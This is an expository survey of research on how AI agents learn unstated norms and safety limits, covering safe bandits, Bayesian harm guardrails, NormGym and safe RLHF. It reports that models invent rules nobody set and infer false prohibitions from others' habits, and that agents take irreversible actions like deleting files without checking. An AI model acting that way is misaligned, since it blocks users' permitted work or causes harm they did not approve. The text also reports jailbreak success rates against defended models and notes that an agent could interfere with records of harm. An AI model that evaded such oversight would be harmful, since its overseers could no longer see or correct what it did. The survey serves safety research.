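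One response is to rely on judgement instead of rules. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution for its models describes rules as predictable and easy to check but liable to "fail to anticipate every situation", and judgement as able to adapt. A safe bandit would then lose its certified set, because the learner computes that set from a stated form of the norm and nobody can compute it from a judgement.

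### Linear limits inside a language model

Choosing the right features can make a complicated norm simple. Suppose a report contains ten dates, all in British order, and the user would also accept them all in American order, but not a mixture. Converting none or all ten is safe, and converting five is worst. A linear limit on the number of conversions can't describe this norm, but a limit on the number of dates that differ from the majority can.

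Nobody has to find such features by hand if a language model has already learned them. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, look for linear constraints in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They start from a result by Lindner and colleagues about learning from safe examples alone. If two behaviours have features $f_1$ and $f_2$, and both satisfy $\phi^\top f \le \xi$, then so does any mixture of them:

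$$\phi^\top\left(\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2\right) \le \xi \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

The tenant could use this without measuring anything. If she knows that 20 open minutes are fine and that 100 muted minutes are fine, she can infer that 10 open minutes together with 50 muted minutes are also fine, as long as the constraint is linear in those features.

With thousands of features, however, computing the region that the safe examples span takes far too long. Chen and colleagues therefore train a classifier on examples of both kinds. A small extra network turns the activations into 16,384 features $f$, and training chooses several dozen constraints at most, so that safe examples satisfy all of them and each unsafe example breaks at least one:

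$$\phi_k^\top f \le \xi_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K$$

Together, the constraints enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides. If the activations are outside this region when the model is about to produce a word, the method searches for a small change that brings them back inside, and the model continues from there.

The examples came from attempts to trick three models into harmful answers. For each model, Chen and colleagues trained on the three most effective of eight attack methods, then tested on all eight plus a ninth, Adaptive Attack, which they did not use in training for any model.

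| Model | Average attack success, before | After | Adaptive Attack, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 60% | 2% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 100% | 14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 100% | 100% |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, although Ministral sometimes produced incoherent text under attack. Nearly all of Qwen2's remaining 11.8 per cent average attack success rate comes from one attack that always succeeded, while the other eight average 0.8 per cent. The constraints usually carried over to attacks outside the training data, but they failed completely on one, and the good results on the other eight would not have predicted that failure.

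The linear form seemed to help with steering. When Chen and colleagues steered Llama2 with the polytope, one automated attack succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they used an ordinary neural network of similar size. The network nevertheless classified examples more accurately, at 97 per cent against 91 per cent for the polytope.

A further test, on 14 categories of harmful text, gives more direct evidence about the shape of norms. With Llama2's features, a single linear constraint recognised text about drug abuse with 94 per cent accuracy. For misinformation, one constraint reached 55 per cent, close to guessing, and the best number of constraints reached only 76 per cent. This is probably because whether a sentence is misinformation depends on facts outside it. The shape also depends on the model. For animal abuse, one constraint reached 94 per cent in Qwen2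 but did no better than chance in Ministral. These results do not show that norms themselves are linear.

The method offers no per-round guarantee, because it keeps one fitted polytope and not a set of all those the data allow. Chen and colleagues do give a bound on how many examples are enough to learn a polytope with error at most $\epsilon$ and confidence $1 - \delta$. With $K$ sides and a margin $\gamma$ between safe and unsafe examples, it is of order

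$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{K \log K}{\gamma^2}\,\log^2\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

This assumes that some polytope separates the examples perfectly and that training finds it. Chen and colleagues say such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. Even if they hold, an error of 0.01 would mean that, on average, one verdict in 100 is wrong for texts like those in the training data. An attacker can choose texts unlike them, where this rate may not hold.

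The method also learns from violations, which a safe bandit must avoid. Learning from violations is reasonable for harmful text, because a laboratory can produce thousands of bad answers that nobody outside it reads, but it is harder to justify collecting examples of betrayed confidences.

### A list of theories instead of a formula

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) drop the formula altogether in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. Their learner has a list of theories, which may be infinite if its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each theory predicts what the learner will observe and how likely an action is to cause harm. Theories can have jumps, exceptions and arbitrary rules. The true theory must be on the list and have a positive prior weight, meaning a probability above zero before any data arrive.

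As data $Z$ come in, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which makes each theory's posterior weight proportional to its prior weight times the probability the theory gave to the data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, where $P(i^*)$ is its prior weight. The proof uses the gambling argument behind Safe-LUCB's confidence set, with the gambler's wealth equal to 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight.

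Two bounds on harm follow. If $h_i$ is the probability of harm under theory $i$, and $h^*$ the probability under the true theory, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, in every round and for every action,

$$h^* \le \frac{\max_i P(i \mid Z)\, h_i}{\delta\, P(i^*)}$$

(With an infinite list, the maximum becomes a least upper bound.) Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. For the other bound, the learner ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true theory's weight always stays above $\alpha$. Since the combined weight is never more than 1, the true theory then stays in the set, and the highest $h_i$ in the set is an upper bound on the true risk. This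 applies the idea of the certified set to theories, with a probability of harm in place of a yes-or-no constraint.

Suppose the assistant has three theories about what happens if it makes a third unrequested change:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection keeps rising gently | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| This user dislikes changes to dates | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
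| Three changes count as taking over | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 0.028. Let the prior weight of the true theory be 0.1 and $\delta$ be 0.05, so that $\delta P(i^*)$ is 0.005. The weak bound is then 0.018/0.005 = 3.6, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For the cautious bound, take $\alpha = 0.0049$. The least probable theory has a weight of 0.01, above the required 0.0049, so it stays in the set and the bound is 0.9.

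An assistant that accepted risks of up to 5 per cent would make the third change if it used the average risk, but refuse it if it used the cautious bound. The right choice depends on how much its designers trust the weights. If the weights are accurate, about 28 in 1,000 such changes would end in harm, and refusing them all would mean losing many useful ones. The cautious bound suits designers who trust the list of theories more than the weights, or who care about the particular user for whom the third theory is true and whose risk is 90 per cent.

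The cautious bound changes abruptly. If the third theory's weight fell below 0.0049, the theory would leave the set and the bound would drop from 0.9 to 0.2. The bound would also be 0.2 if the prior weight of the truth were 0.3, because $\alpha$ could then be almost 0.015. But nobody knows which theory is true or what its prior weight is, so designers have to choose a minimum weight, and they get no protection if the true theory started below it.

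The number of observations needed to rule out a false theory grows slowly with the length of the list. With 1,000 equally weighted theories and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. Suppose the user complains about some kind of change 5 per cent of the time, and a false theory predicts 50 per cent. On average, it takes about 20 independent observations to remove that theory from the set. With a million theories, it takes about 34. But if two theories predict the same observations, no number of observations can distinguish them. The gentle theory and the taking-over theory make the same predictions for sessions with one change, so the assistant could make one change per session for years without altering their relative weights.

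Bengio and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two theories agree on everything except that one is about harm and the other about *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, the data cannot distinguish the two. For an agent among people, one theory might be about whether the user objects, and the other about whether the user is heard to object. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the cautious set very probably contains both theories until the record first fails, so if the true theory counts interference with the record as harm, the agent can avoid the first such act.

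### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulation. Each of ten actions had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features earned reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory, and all were equally likely at the start. An episode lasted up to 25 rounds, but if the reward in any round exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. More rewarding actions were therefore more dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

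A guardrail rejected any action whose estimated risk was above a cut-off. With a very small $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When $\alpha$ was large, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

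The theorem is little help in choosing a middle value of $\alpha$. Each theory has a prior weight of about 0.001, so at $\delta = 0.05$ the guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005, where the guardrail is most conservative. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the formula for how often the bound holds gives a negative number.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory, with a cut-off of 10 per cent risk per action, still led to many explosions. If every action carries exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93 per cent. The simulation also made the learner's task easier in two ways. The list of theories always included the true one, and the episode ended without harm if the guardrail rejected every action.

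### What someone still has to supply

| Approach | What it takes for granted | A failure if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Amani and colleagues | The features, and that their effects add up | The assistant certifies three changes |
| Sui and colleagues | Which actions are close, and how fast the constraint can change | A small step crosses the limit |
| Sridharan and Yoo | A class of functions that contains the constraint | Every function left in the class calls a violation safe |
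| Chen and colleagues | Labelled examples that resemble future cases | One attack always succeeds on Qwen2 |
| Bengio and colleagues | A list that contains the truth, with a minimum weight | The weights settle on a false theory |

Closeness is harder to define for an agent's actions than for a tenant's choice of hour. A letter with test results addressed to a patient's employer differs from one addressed to the patient by only one line. Conformal Policy Control avoids this problem because it needs no model of the constraint.

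Bengio and colleagues point out that if the truth is missing from the list and the data are independent draws from one source, the weights concentrate on the theories whose predictions come closest to the data. But a theory can predict the data perfectly and still be wrong about harm. For example, if nobody had put the taking-over theory on the assistant's list, the gentle theory would have matched every session with one change.

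A list of theories has an advantage over a formula fitted to the assistant's own readings, because a theory can make predictions about anything the assistant observes. Suppose the assistant sees the user thank a colleague who made three unrequested changes to a similar document. Suppose also that the chance of such thanks is 99.9 per cent under the gentle theory, 80 per cent if the user dislikes changes to dates, and 10 per cent if three changes count as taking over. This observation lowers the weight of the taking-over theory from 0.01 to 0.001. That theory then drops out of the cautious set, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Thirteen more observations like it would also remove the theory about dates and bring the bound down to 0.001. The assistant would not have had to make three changes itself, but all its theories assume that the user judges it by the same standard as a colleague,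 and that assumption would have to be true.

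## What evidence shows an agent where the limit lies?

The assistant that makes unrequested changes ruled out its worst theory because it happened to see its user thank a colleague. In safe bandits, the learner normally gets evidence more regularly, through a noisy reading of the constraint value after each action, even one well inside the limit. One unrequested change produces an average reading of 0.2 and two produce 0.4, so the assistant can see that it is getting closer to the limit of 1 and slow down before reaching it.

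This feedback assumption suits a voltmeter or a blood test better than it suits people. Drawing on studies of human groups, Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance, displays of disapproval, withdrawal of cooperation and exclusion as typical sanctions. They add that online communities often remove a post without explaining why. Such a reaction is a yes or a no rather than a number. It often comes only after a violation, may come weeks late, and may not identify the act that caused it.

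### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose the assistant's user objects whenever $a \cdot x$ exceeds 1 and otherwise stays silent. The assistant makes only certified changes, which are safe for every value of $a$ it still considers plausible. All those values therefore predict silence, and when silence follows, Bayes' rule leaves their weights as they were:

$$P(a \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid a)\,P(a)}{P(\text{silence})} = \frac{1 \cdot P(a)}{1} = P(a)$$

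After 10,000 silent sessions, the assistant has learned nothing, because it could learn only from a change it has not certified, and the per-round guarantee forbids such changes. With this kind of feedback, even an assistant that makes a change in every session falls into the trap that Sridharan and Yoo describe, just as the assistant that made no changes did.

The argument depends on the user being perfectly consistent. Sridharan and Yoo's own yes-or-no feedback avoids the problem because the odds of an objection vary with the constraint value, even inside the limit. For example, the chance that the user objects to $x$ changes might be

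$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(ax - 1)}}$$

This is one half at the limit. A larger $k$ means a firmer user, whose reactions switch more sharply from silence to objection. The table shows roughly how many sessions with one change the assistant needs before the evidence favours the true value, $a = 0.2$, over $a = 0.4$ by 20 to 1.

| Feedback | Objections if $a = 0.2$ | Objections if $a = 0.4$ | Sessions needed |
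|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading (standard deviation 1) | – | – | 150 |
| Yes or no, wavering user ($k = 1$) | 31% | 35% | 680 |
| Yes or no, firm user ($k = 10$) | 0.03% | 0.25% | 2,040 |
| Yes or no, perfectly consistent user | 0% | 0% | Never enough |

The assistant would learn about the limit sooner from a user who objects to 31 per cent of harmless changes, though such a user would be tiring to work for. Closer to the limit, it learns faster from a firm user. Once the assistant has certified two changes, 26 sessions with the firm user are enough, because if $a$ were 0.4, the user would object to two changes 12 per cent of the time. Yes-or-no reactions from firm people are most informative close to the limit, where a mistake is also most likely.

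Silence can also have causes unrelated to the limit. The user may not have opened the document, may be too polite to complain, or may have stopped expecting the assistant to listen. If the assistant counts all such silence as approval, it will certify too many actions as safe, and the failure probability δ doesn't cover this error.

### One verdict on a whole day's work

A late reaction raises a different problem, which is to work out what it was about. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a learner on sequences of actions, each with a single label that says whether the whole sequence was safe. The learner doesn't know the cost of any action, the limit, or how many constraints there are. It writes its estimate that the first $t$ steps are safe as a product of one factor per step:

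$$\hat P(\text{safe up to step } t) = \hat p_1 \cdot \hat p_2 \cdots \hat p_t$$

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and a low factor means that the step made the sequence much less likely to be acceptable. Suppose an assistant renames a file, corrects a date and forwards a report, and the user is unhappy that evening. A learner trained on many labelled days might estimate a 95 per cent chance that the day is still acceptable after the renaming, 93 per cent after the date correction and 19 per cent after the forwarding. The factors are then 0.95, 0.98 and 0.20, so the learner assigns most of the blame to forwarding the report.

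To learn this, the assistant needs labels for bad days as well as good ones, so some bad days must already have happened. In Low and Kumar's experiments, a script that applied the true rule supplied the labels, so the experiments did not test how consistently people would give them. The learner has to keep only about 90 per cent of sequences safe, because Low and Kumar expect a target of 100 per cent to make it highly conservative.

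Since no factor can exceed 1, nothing the assistant does later can make up for an earlier step. Low and Kumar defend this by arguing that, in most safety-critical settings, later actions cannot undo an unsafe one. Their argument is less convincing for norms, since a quick apology often makes up for a violation.

### Learning a hidden norm from public sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current AI agents learn a limit from the reactions of simulated people. The agent being tested is a newcomer to a café drawn as a grid and has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door. It shares the room with five to nine scripted agents, whose shirt colours show which of three social groups they belong to. The same hidden norm applies to everyone. An agent can break the norm, but a red X then marks it for one step, in full view, and it loses 20 points,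 as much as both goals together are worth.

The 50 norms are arbitrary, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering how people behave in cafés. They belong to four families:

- Access (12 norms) covers where an agent may go. In one, nobody may leave through the left door.
- Procedure (11 norms) covers how or when an agent may act. In one, agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination (16 norms) covers the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag or follow the wall.
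- Allocation (11 norms) covers shared space. In one, at most two agents may be in a marked zone at once, and in another, each group has its own seats.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees the room, moves or waits, and writes down its current belief about the norm. One scripted agent ignores the norm during this phase so that the newcomer can observe sanctions. Li and colleagues then freeze the newcomer's last stated belief and test it in three new café episodes and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without any violations.

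| Joint success (%) | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human results | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

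Four smaller open-weight models never exceeded 4 per cent overall. Conventional reinforcement learners, which trained for a million steps on each norm separately, reached 8 to 13 per cent in the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate roughly doubled when it knew the norm, so most of its difficulty was finding out what the norm was. The human figure shows that people can solve the task, but not how well an average person does, because Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a subset of 25, so each result is the best of about four attempts.

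Li and colleagues examined what the models learned from by having a language model score every stated belief against the true norm. The stronger models' beliefs became more accurate for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated belief was that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction over the next 56 steps, but the belief did not change until one of the model's own moves brought a penalty.

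The design of the test may explain part of this difference. The prompt described the model's own sanctions in words, whereas the model had to spot the red marks on other agents in a picture. But people who did the task mostly reported relying on watching others, or equally on others and on their own violations.

The models learned most from their own violations. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to give such an agent a per-round guarantee, because the guarantee rules out those violations. Watching would have been safe, since the newcomer could have stood still while the scripted offender was sanctioned, and hardly any of the 50 norms seem to forbid standing still.

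Watching others also avoids the problem with silence, because other people do things the newcomer has not certified. If someone does something that might be forbidden and nobody reacts, that is evidence that the act is allowed. Suppose one theory predicts a sanction for the act 90 per cent of the time and another predicts none. Seeing three such acts go unpunished reduces the first theory's odds relative to the second by a factor of a thousand. A learner with a list of theories, like the one Bengio and colleagues describe, would therefore have dropped GPT-5.6 Sol's belief almost immediately.

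Training helped a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Its joint success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent when it practised both choosing permitted actions and judging other agents' actions. Practising only one of these skills raised the rate to no more than 4 per cent. Even the trained model hardly changed its beliefs after watching other agents. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

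Norms in real communities are in some ways harder to infer than those in NormGym, where sanctions are immediate, public and always correct, and the norm never changes during a run. But few workplaces have norms as strange as moving only on even-numbered turns, so an agent's general knowledge would be more useful in a workplace.

### Telling norms from habits

In the debates that Wynn and colleagues staged, the sanction was "no response", which was harder to interpret than a red X. A newcomer that received it could tell that its message had broken the norm, but not which part was wrong or missing. Newcomers that had only a record of recent debates never got more than 30 per cent of the exam questions right. They did worse than newcomers that could exchange reasons without following any norm.

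The newcomers that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits from other agents, even when the component that edited their messages gave extra weight to sanctions. One such component compared accepted messages with refused ones, and another recorded what each agent seemed to expect. Both reduced the copying but did not stop it. Under the word limit, long-winded habits reduced both the accuracy and the norm-following of the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, by more than half. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with preschool children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a downside.

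A similar test in NormGym seems to give a different result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move or always leaving by the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which each forbade a particular door. On one of them, it inferred rules about queueing and giving way from the pauses.

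The two results can be reconciled. NormGym's test measured success, and a newcomer can succeed while copying a pointless habit, such as leaving by the bottom door because everyone else does. The test also used only norms that the model had already mastered. Finally, a red X identifies a single move, whereas a refusal in the debates covered a whole message.

NormGym's other data suggest that strong models do add rules of their own. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43 per cent were neither part of the norm nor implied by it. In one case, it described the queue correctly but added rules about an exit route and areas to keep clear. So GPT-5.6 Sol can probably find the enforced rule among irrelevant habits when sanctions are precise, but there is little reason to think that current models generally learn only the enforced rule.

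In the debates, too, the newcomer had useful evidence that involved no violation. The habits belonged to individual agents, so a newcomer could have noticed that members without a given habit still got answers. An agent that mistakes individual habits for norms will infer false prohibitions, which mostly keep it from doing useful work, and false requirements, which can do more harm. For example, if one colleague ends every email with a joke, the agent may add a joke to a letter of condolence.

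### Limits an agent can look up

Sometimes an agent can find a limit without anyone reacting. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday phone tasks with requirements that the user didn't mention. A language model simulated the phone from a written description of its apps, settings and rules. In one task, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, sharing her wireless earphones. The agent has to notice that the sound is in stereo and mostly in the right ear, switch to mono, centre the balance, and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. It can discover most of this by reading the settings, without changing anything.

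Other tasks concern irreversible actions and privacy. A request to delete old documents doesn't cover active projects or files without a backup, and an email thread for a new supplier may contain internal comments about prices. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of tasks, and the weakest did so in 4.9 per cent. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7 per cent of the individual requirements on average. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on irreversible actions, with 50 per cent.

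Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the missing information. Often it acted without checking sources such as the calendar. In other cases, it turned on a feature but not the settings the feature needed, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

The pass rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also did not let agents ask the user anything. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

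These tasks require a different ability from NormGym's. The simulated phone gives the same neutral confirmation whether the agent deletes a duplicate or the only copy of a file, so the agent can't learn from it that people mind losing an only copy. The agent has to know that already and then check whether the file is the only copy. In NormGym, the agent can see the whole room but can't know in advance how the queue should bend.

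If an agent's beliefs about norms are treated as a weighted list of theories, training gives a language model high starting weights for familiar norms, so a single fact about the situation may be enough to show which one applies. A strange local norm starts with a very low weight, and the agent must see many reactions before that weight rises. Li and colleagues give the example of a care-home robot that may know from training to knock on bedroom doors, but has to learn on the spot who may change the television channel and how the residents line up for snacks. A good score on familiar limits is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope with unfamiliar ones.

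Looking things up is close to ideal for a safe learner because it provides information at little risk. But some lookups are themselves off limits. Checking the calendar before silencing a phone is fine, but reading through a user's messages to find out what they are sensitive about would probably break the sort of limit the agent was trying to respect.

### Learning a constraint from comparisons

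Developers do not have to wait for people to react. They can also collect judgements for the purpose. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a constraint from two kinds of answers, namely which of two sequences of actions is preferable and whether each is safe. The usual way to use comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in cost into the odds of a preference. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of two sequences, then

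$$P(\text{the first is preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{C_1 - C_2}}$$

An agent can learn the order of costs from comparisons more reliably than their size. Suppose an assistant's cost is 0.5 on nine days out of ten and 10 on the remaining day, and the average must not exceed 1. The true average is 1.45. A model that estimated the bad day's cost at 1.5 would still rank the days correctly and label each one correctly as safe or unsafe, but its estimated average would be 0.6, so an assistant that relied on it would wrongly conclude that it was well under the limit.

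Li, Ruan and Geng argue that safety costs often look like this because one failure leads to others, as when a robot hits an obstacle and is then badly placed for what comes next. Their remedy is to add a "dead zone" above the limit, so that training pushes the estimated cost of unsafe sequences past the limit by an extra amount $\delta$ (here a distance, not the failure probability).

With the standard model, the robot's final policy exceeded the true cost limit in five of six simulated tasks. With the dead zone, it stayed within the limit in all six, though usually with somewhat less reward. In the hardest navigation task, where the limit was 40, the average cost was 50.8 with the standard model and 37.5 with the dead zone. A dead zone twice as large made the robot too conservative.

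This improves the estimate of the limit but does not make learning safe. The method needs examples of unsafe behaviour, and the theorem covers only the result of training, not the robot's behaviour during it. Li, Ruan and Geng also assume that people's answers are consistent and noise-free, which they name as a limitation.

### Keeping the training itself safe

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety test at the end. They set aside some prompts, train the model on the rest, and then calculate an upper bound on its average harm from its answers to the prompts they set aside:

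$$\text{upper bound} = \text{average harm} + t \cdot \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{\text{number of answers}}}$$

The factor $t$ comes from standard statistical tables and depends on the allowed failure probability. Suppose the limit is 0, the average is −0.1, the standard deviation is 1 and the failure probability is 5 per cent. With 400 answers the bound is about −0.02, which is below the limit, so the model passes. With 100 answers the bound is about 0.07, so the method returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can go back to the old model.

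This protects the people who use the finished model, provided that the harm scores, which come from another trained model, are accurate. It does not limit how many harmful answers the model gives during training. That matters little if only the laboratory sees those answers, but it makes the protection less useful for an agent that learns while it works with people.

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) impose the stricter requirement that every version of the model that runs during training must satisfy the constraint. This includes the slightly altered versions that the method tries only to see which changes would help.

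The method relies on absolute safety judgements, in which evaluators judge whether a single response is acceptable. It assumes that the chance of a yes rises with the response's slack in a known way. With the same formula as in the Bradley–Terry model, a response with slack 1 gets a yes from 73 per cent of evaluators, one with slack 0.5 from 62 per cent, and one exactly on the limit from half of them. The learner can therefore estimate a response's slack from the share of evaluators who say yes, which it could not do from one evaluator's answer.

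Each round of training then works as follows:

1. The current model produces many responses, and the learner uses the evaluators' judgements to estimate the model's average slack. It subtracts a margin for error.
2. Slightly altered versions of the model respond to the same prompts with the same random numbers. Evaluators compare the results with the originals, which shows how each alteration affects helpfulness and harm.
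3. The learner changes the model in the direction that most increases

$$\text{helpfulness} + \eta \log(\text{slack})$$

4. It keeps the change small enough that the slack cannot fall by more than half in one round.

The logarithm drops more steeply as the slack approaches zero, so this term pushes the model back more strongly the closer it gets to the limit. The number $\eta$ sets how far from the limit this effect becomes significant. With several constraints, each adds its own logarithm.

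In a test with a small language model, the researchers estimated that 43.5 per cent of the model versions a comparison method produced during training broke the constraint, while none of the new method's versions did. The new method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 for the comparison method. The test was modest, with only eight adjustable numbers and simulated evaluators.

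The theorem requires a starting model that satisfies every constraint with some slack, so it still relies on a known safe default. It also requires that the model's behaviour change smoothly and that, near any limit, some change to the model moves it away from that limit. As in most of the bandit papers, the constraint applies only to an average.

Turning yes-or-no answers into readings also takes many answers. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe model, leaving out constants and logarithms and assuming a small model, a learner with direct readings needs about $1/\varepsilon^6$ responses. The method of Chen, Huang and colleagues needs about as many responses, but also $1/\varepsilon^8$ human answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a million responses and a hundred million answers. Their language-model test used 256 simulated evaluators for each of 1,024 responses in each of 300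 rounds, or nearly 79 million safety judgements. If evaluators hardly ever disagreed, almost everyone would say yes to any response well inside the limit, and the learner would need even more answers to measure its slack. An assistant in an office usually has only one user to judge its changes, and that user has limited time.

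## Can asking people replace trial and error?

The tenant who could not get from playing at three o'clock to playing at nine in small steps could ask the building's caretaker whether nine is allowed. Similarly, an AI agent can ask its user, or someone else who knows the local norms, before it tries anything new.

People have limited time and sometimes give wrong answers, and an agent that asked before every action would save them little work. Asking can replace trial and error only if the agent needs answers less often as it learns, without becoming less safe.

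### Small risks that add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that may do irreparable harm. In each round the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who tells it what he would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs:

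$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent never observes these payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing. They don't discuss unstated norms, so applying their work to norms is an analogy. It seems fair for acts that nobody can undo, such as revealing a secret.

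Small risks matter a great deal when payoffs are multiplied across rounds. An agent with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure in each round has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of getting through 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of getting through 5,000 is under 1 per cent.

An agent whose risk of causing a catastrophe falls every round may still be almost certain to cause one eventually. Suppose the risk in round $t$ is 1 per cent divided by $\sqrt{t}$. The average risk per round is then 0.02 per cent over the first 10,000 rounds and 0.002 per cent over the first million, so the agent is learning well by the usual standard of regret. Yet its chance of having avoided a catastrophe is 14 per cent after 10,000 rounds and about 2 in a billion after a million.

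Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the difference between two products, one for the mentor's own choices and one for the agent's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation $x$. As runs get longer, the expected total regret and the share of rounds with a question must both approach zero.

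### Why a few questions may not be enough

An answer is useful beyond one round only if it says something about other situations. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption about this local generalisation. If the agent is in situation $x$ and does what the mentor recommended for $x'$, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's real choice by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations:

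$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The caretaker's advice about three o'clock is probably good for ten past three, and less reliable for half past four.

This assumption alone does not make it safe to ask only occasionally. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some cases the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe even though the mentor never would.

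The paper builds such a case by dividing the possible situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help predict which is safe in the next. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so the risk changes gradually, as local generalisation requires.

Suppose the situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. If we divide the range into 10,000 equal sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of them and can only guess there. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times. Each mistake adds a risk of only 0.0025 per cent on average, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through the run.

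With a million sections, the mistakes would be so mild that the agent would usually survive. The proof therefore needs far more sections than questions but far fewer than rounds. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, some number of sections meets both conditions in any long enough run.

### When asking less and less is safe

Few norms are as erratic as the one in this proof. Suppose the tenant knows that the caretaker allows music until some hour and forbids it afterwards, but doesn't know the hour. Each time she asks about an hour, his answer rules out many possible cut-offs. If he allows music at eight o'clock, she knows that he also allows it at seven.

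The positive theorem assumes this kind of knowledge. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. For cut-off rules, the VC dimension is 1, because no such rule forbids an earlier hour and allows a later one. In the worst case above, it equals the number of sections.

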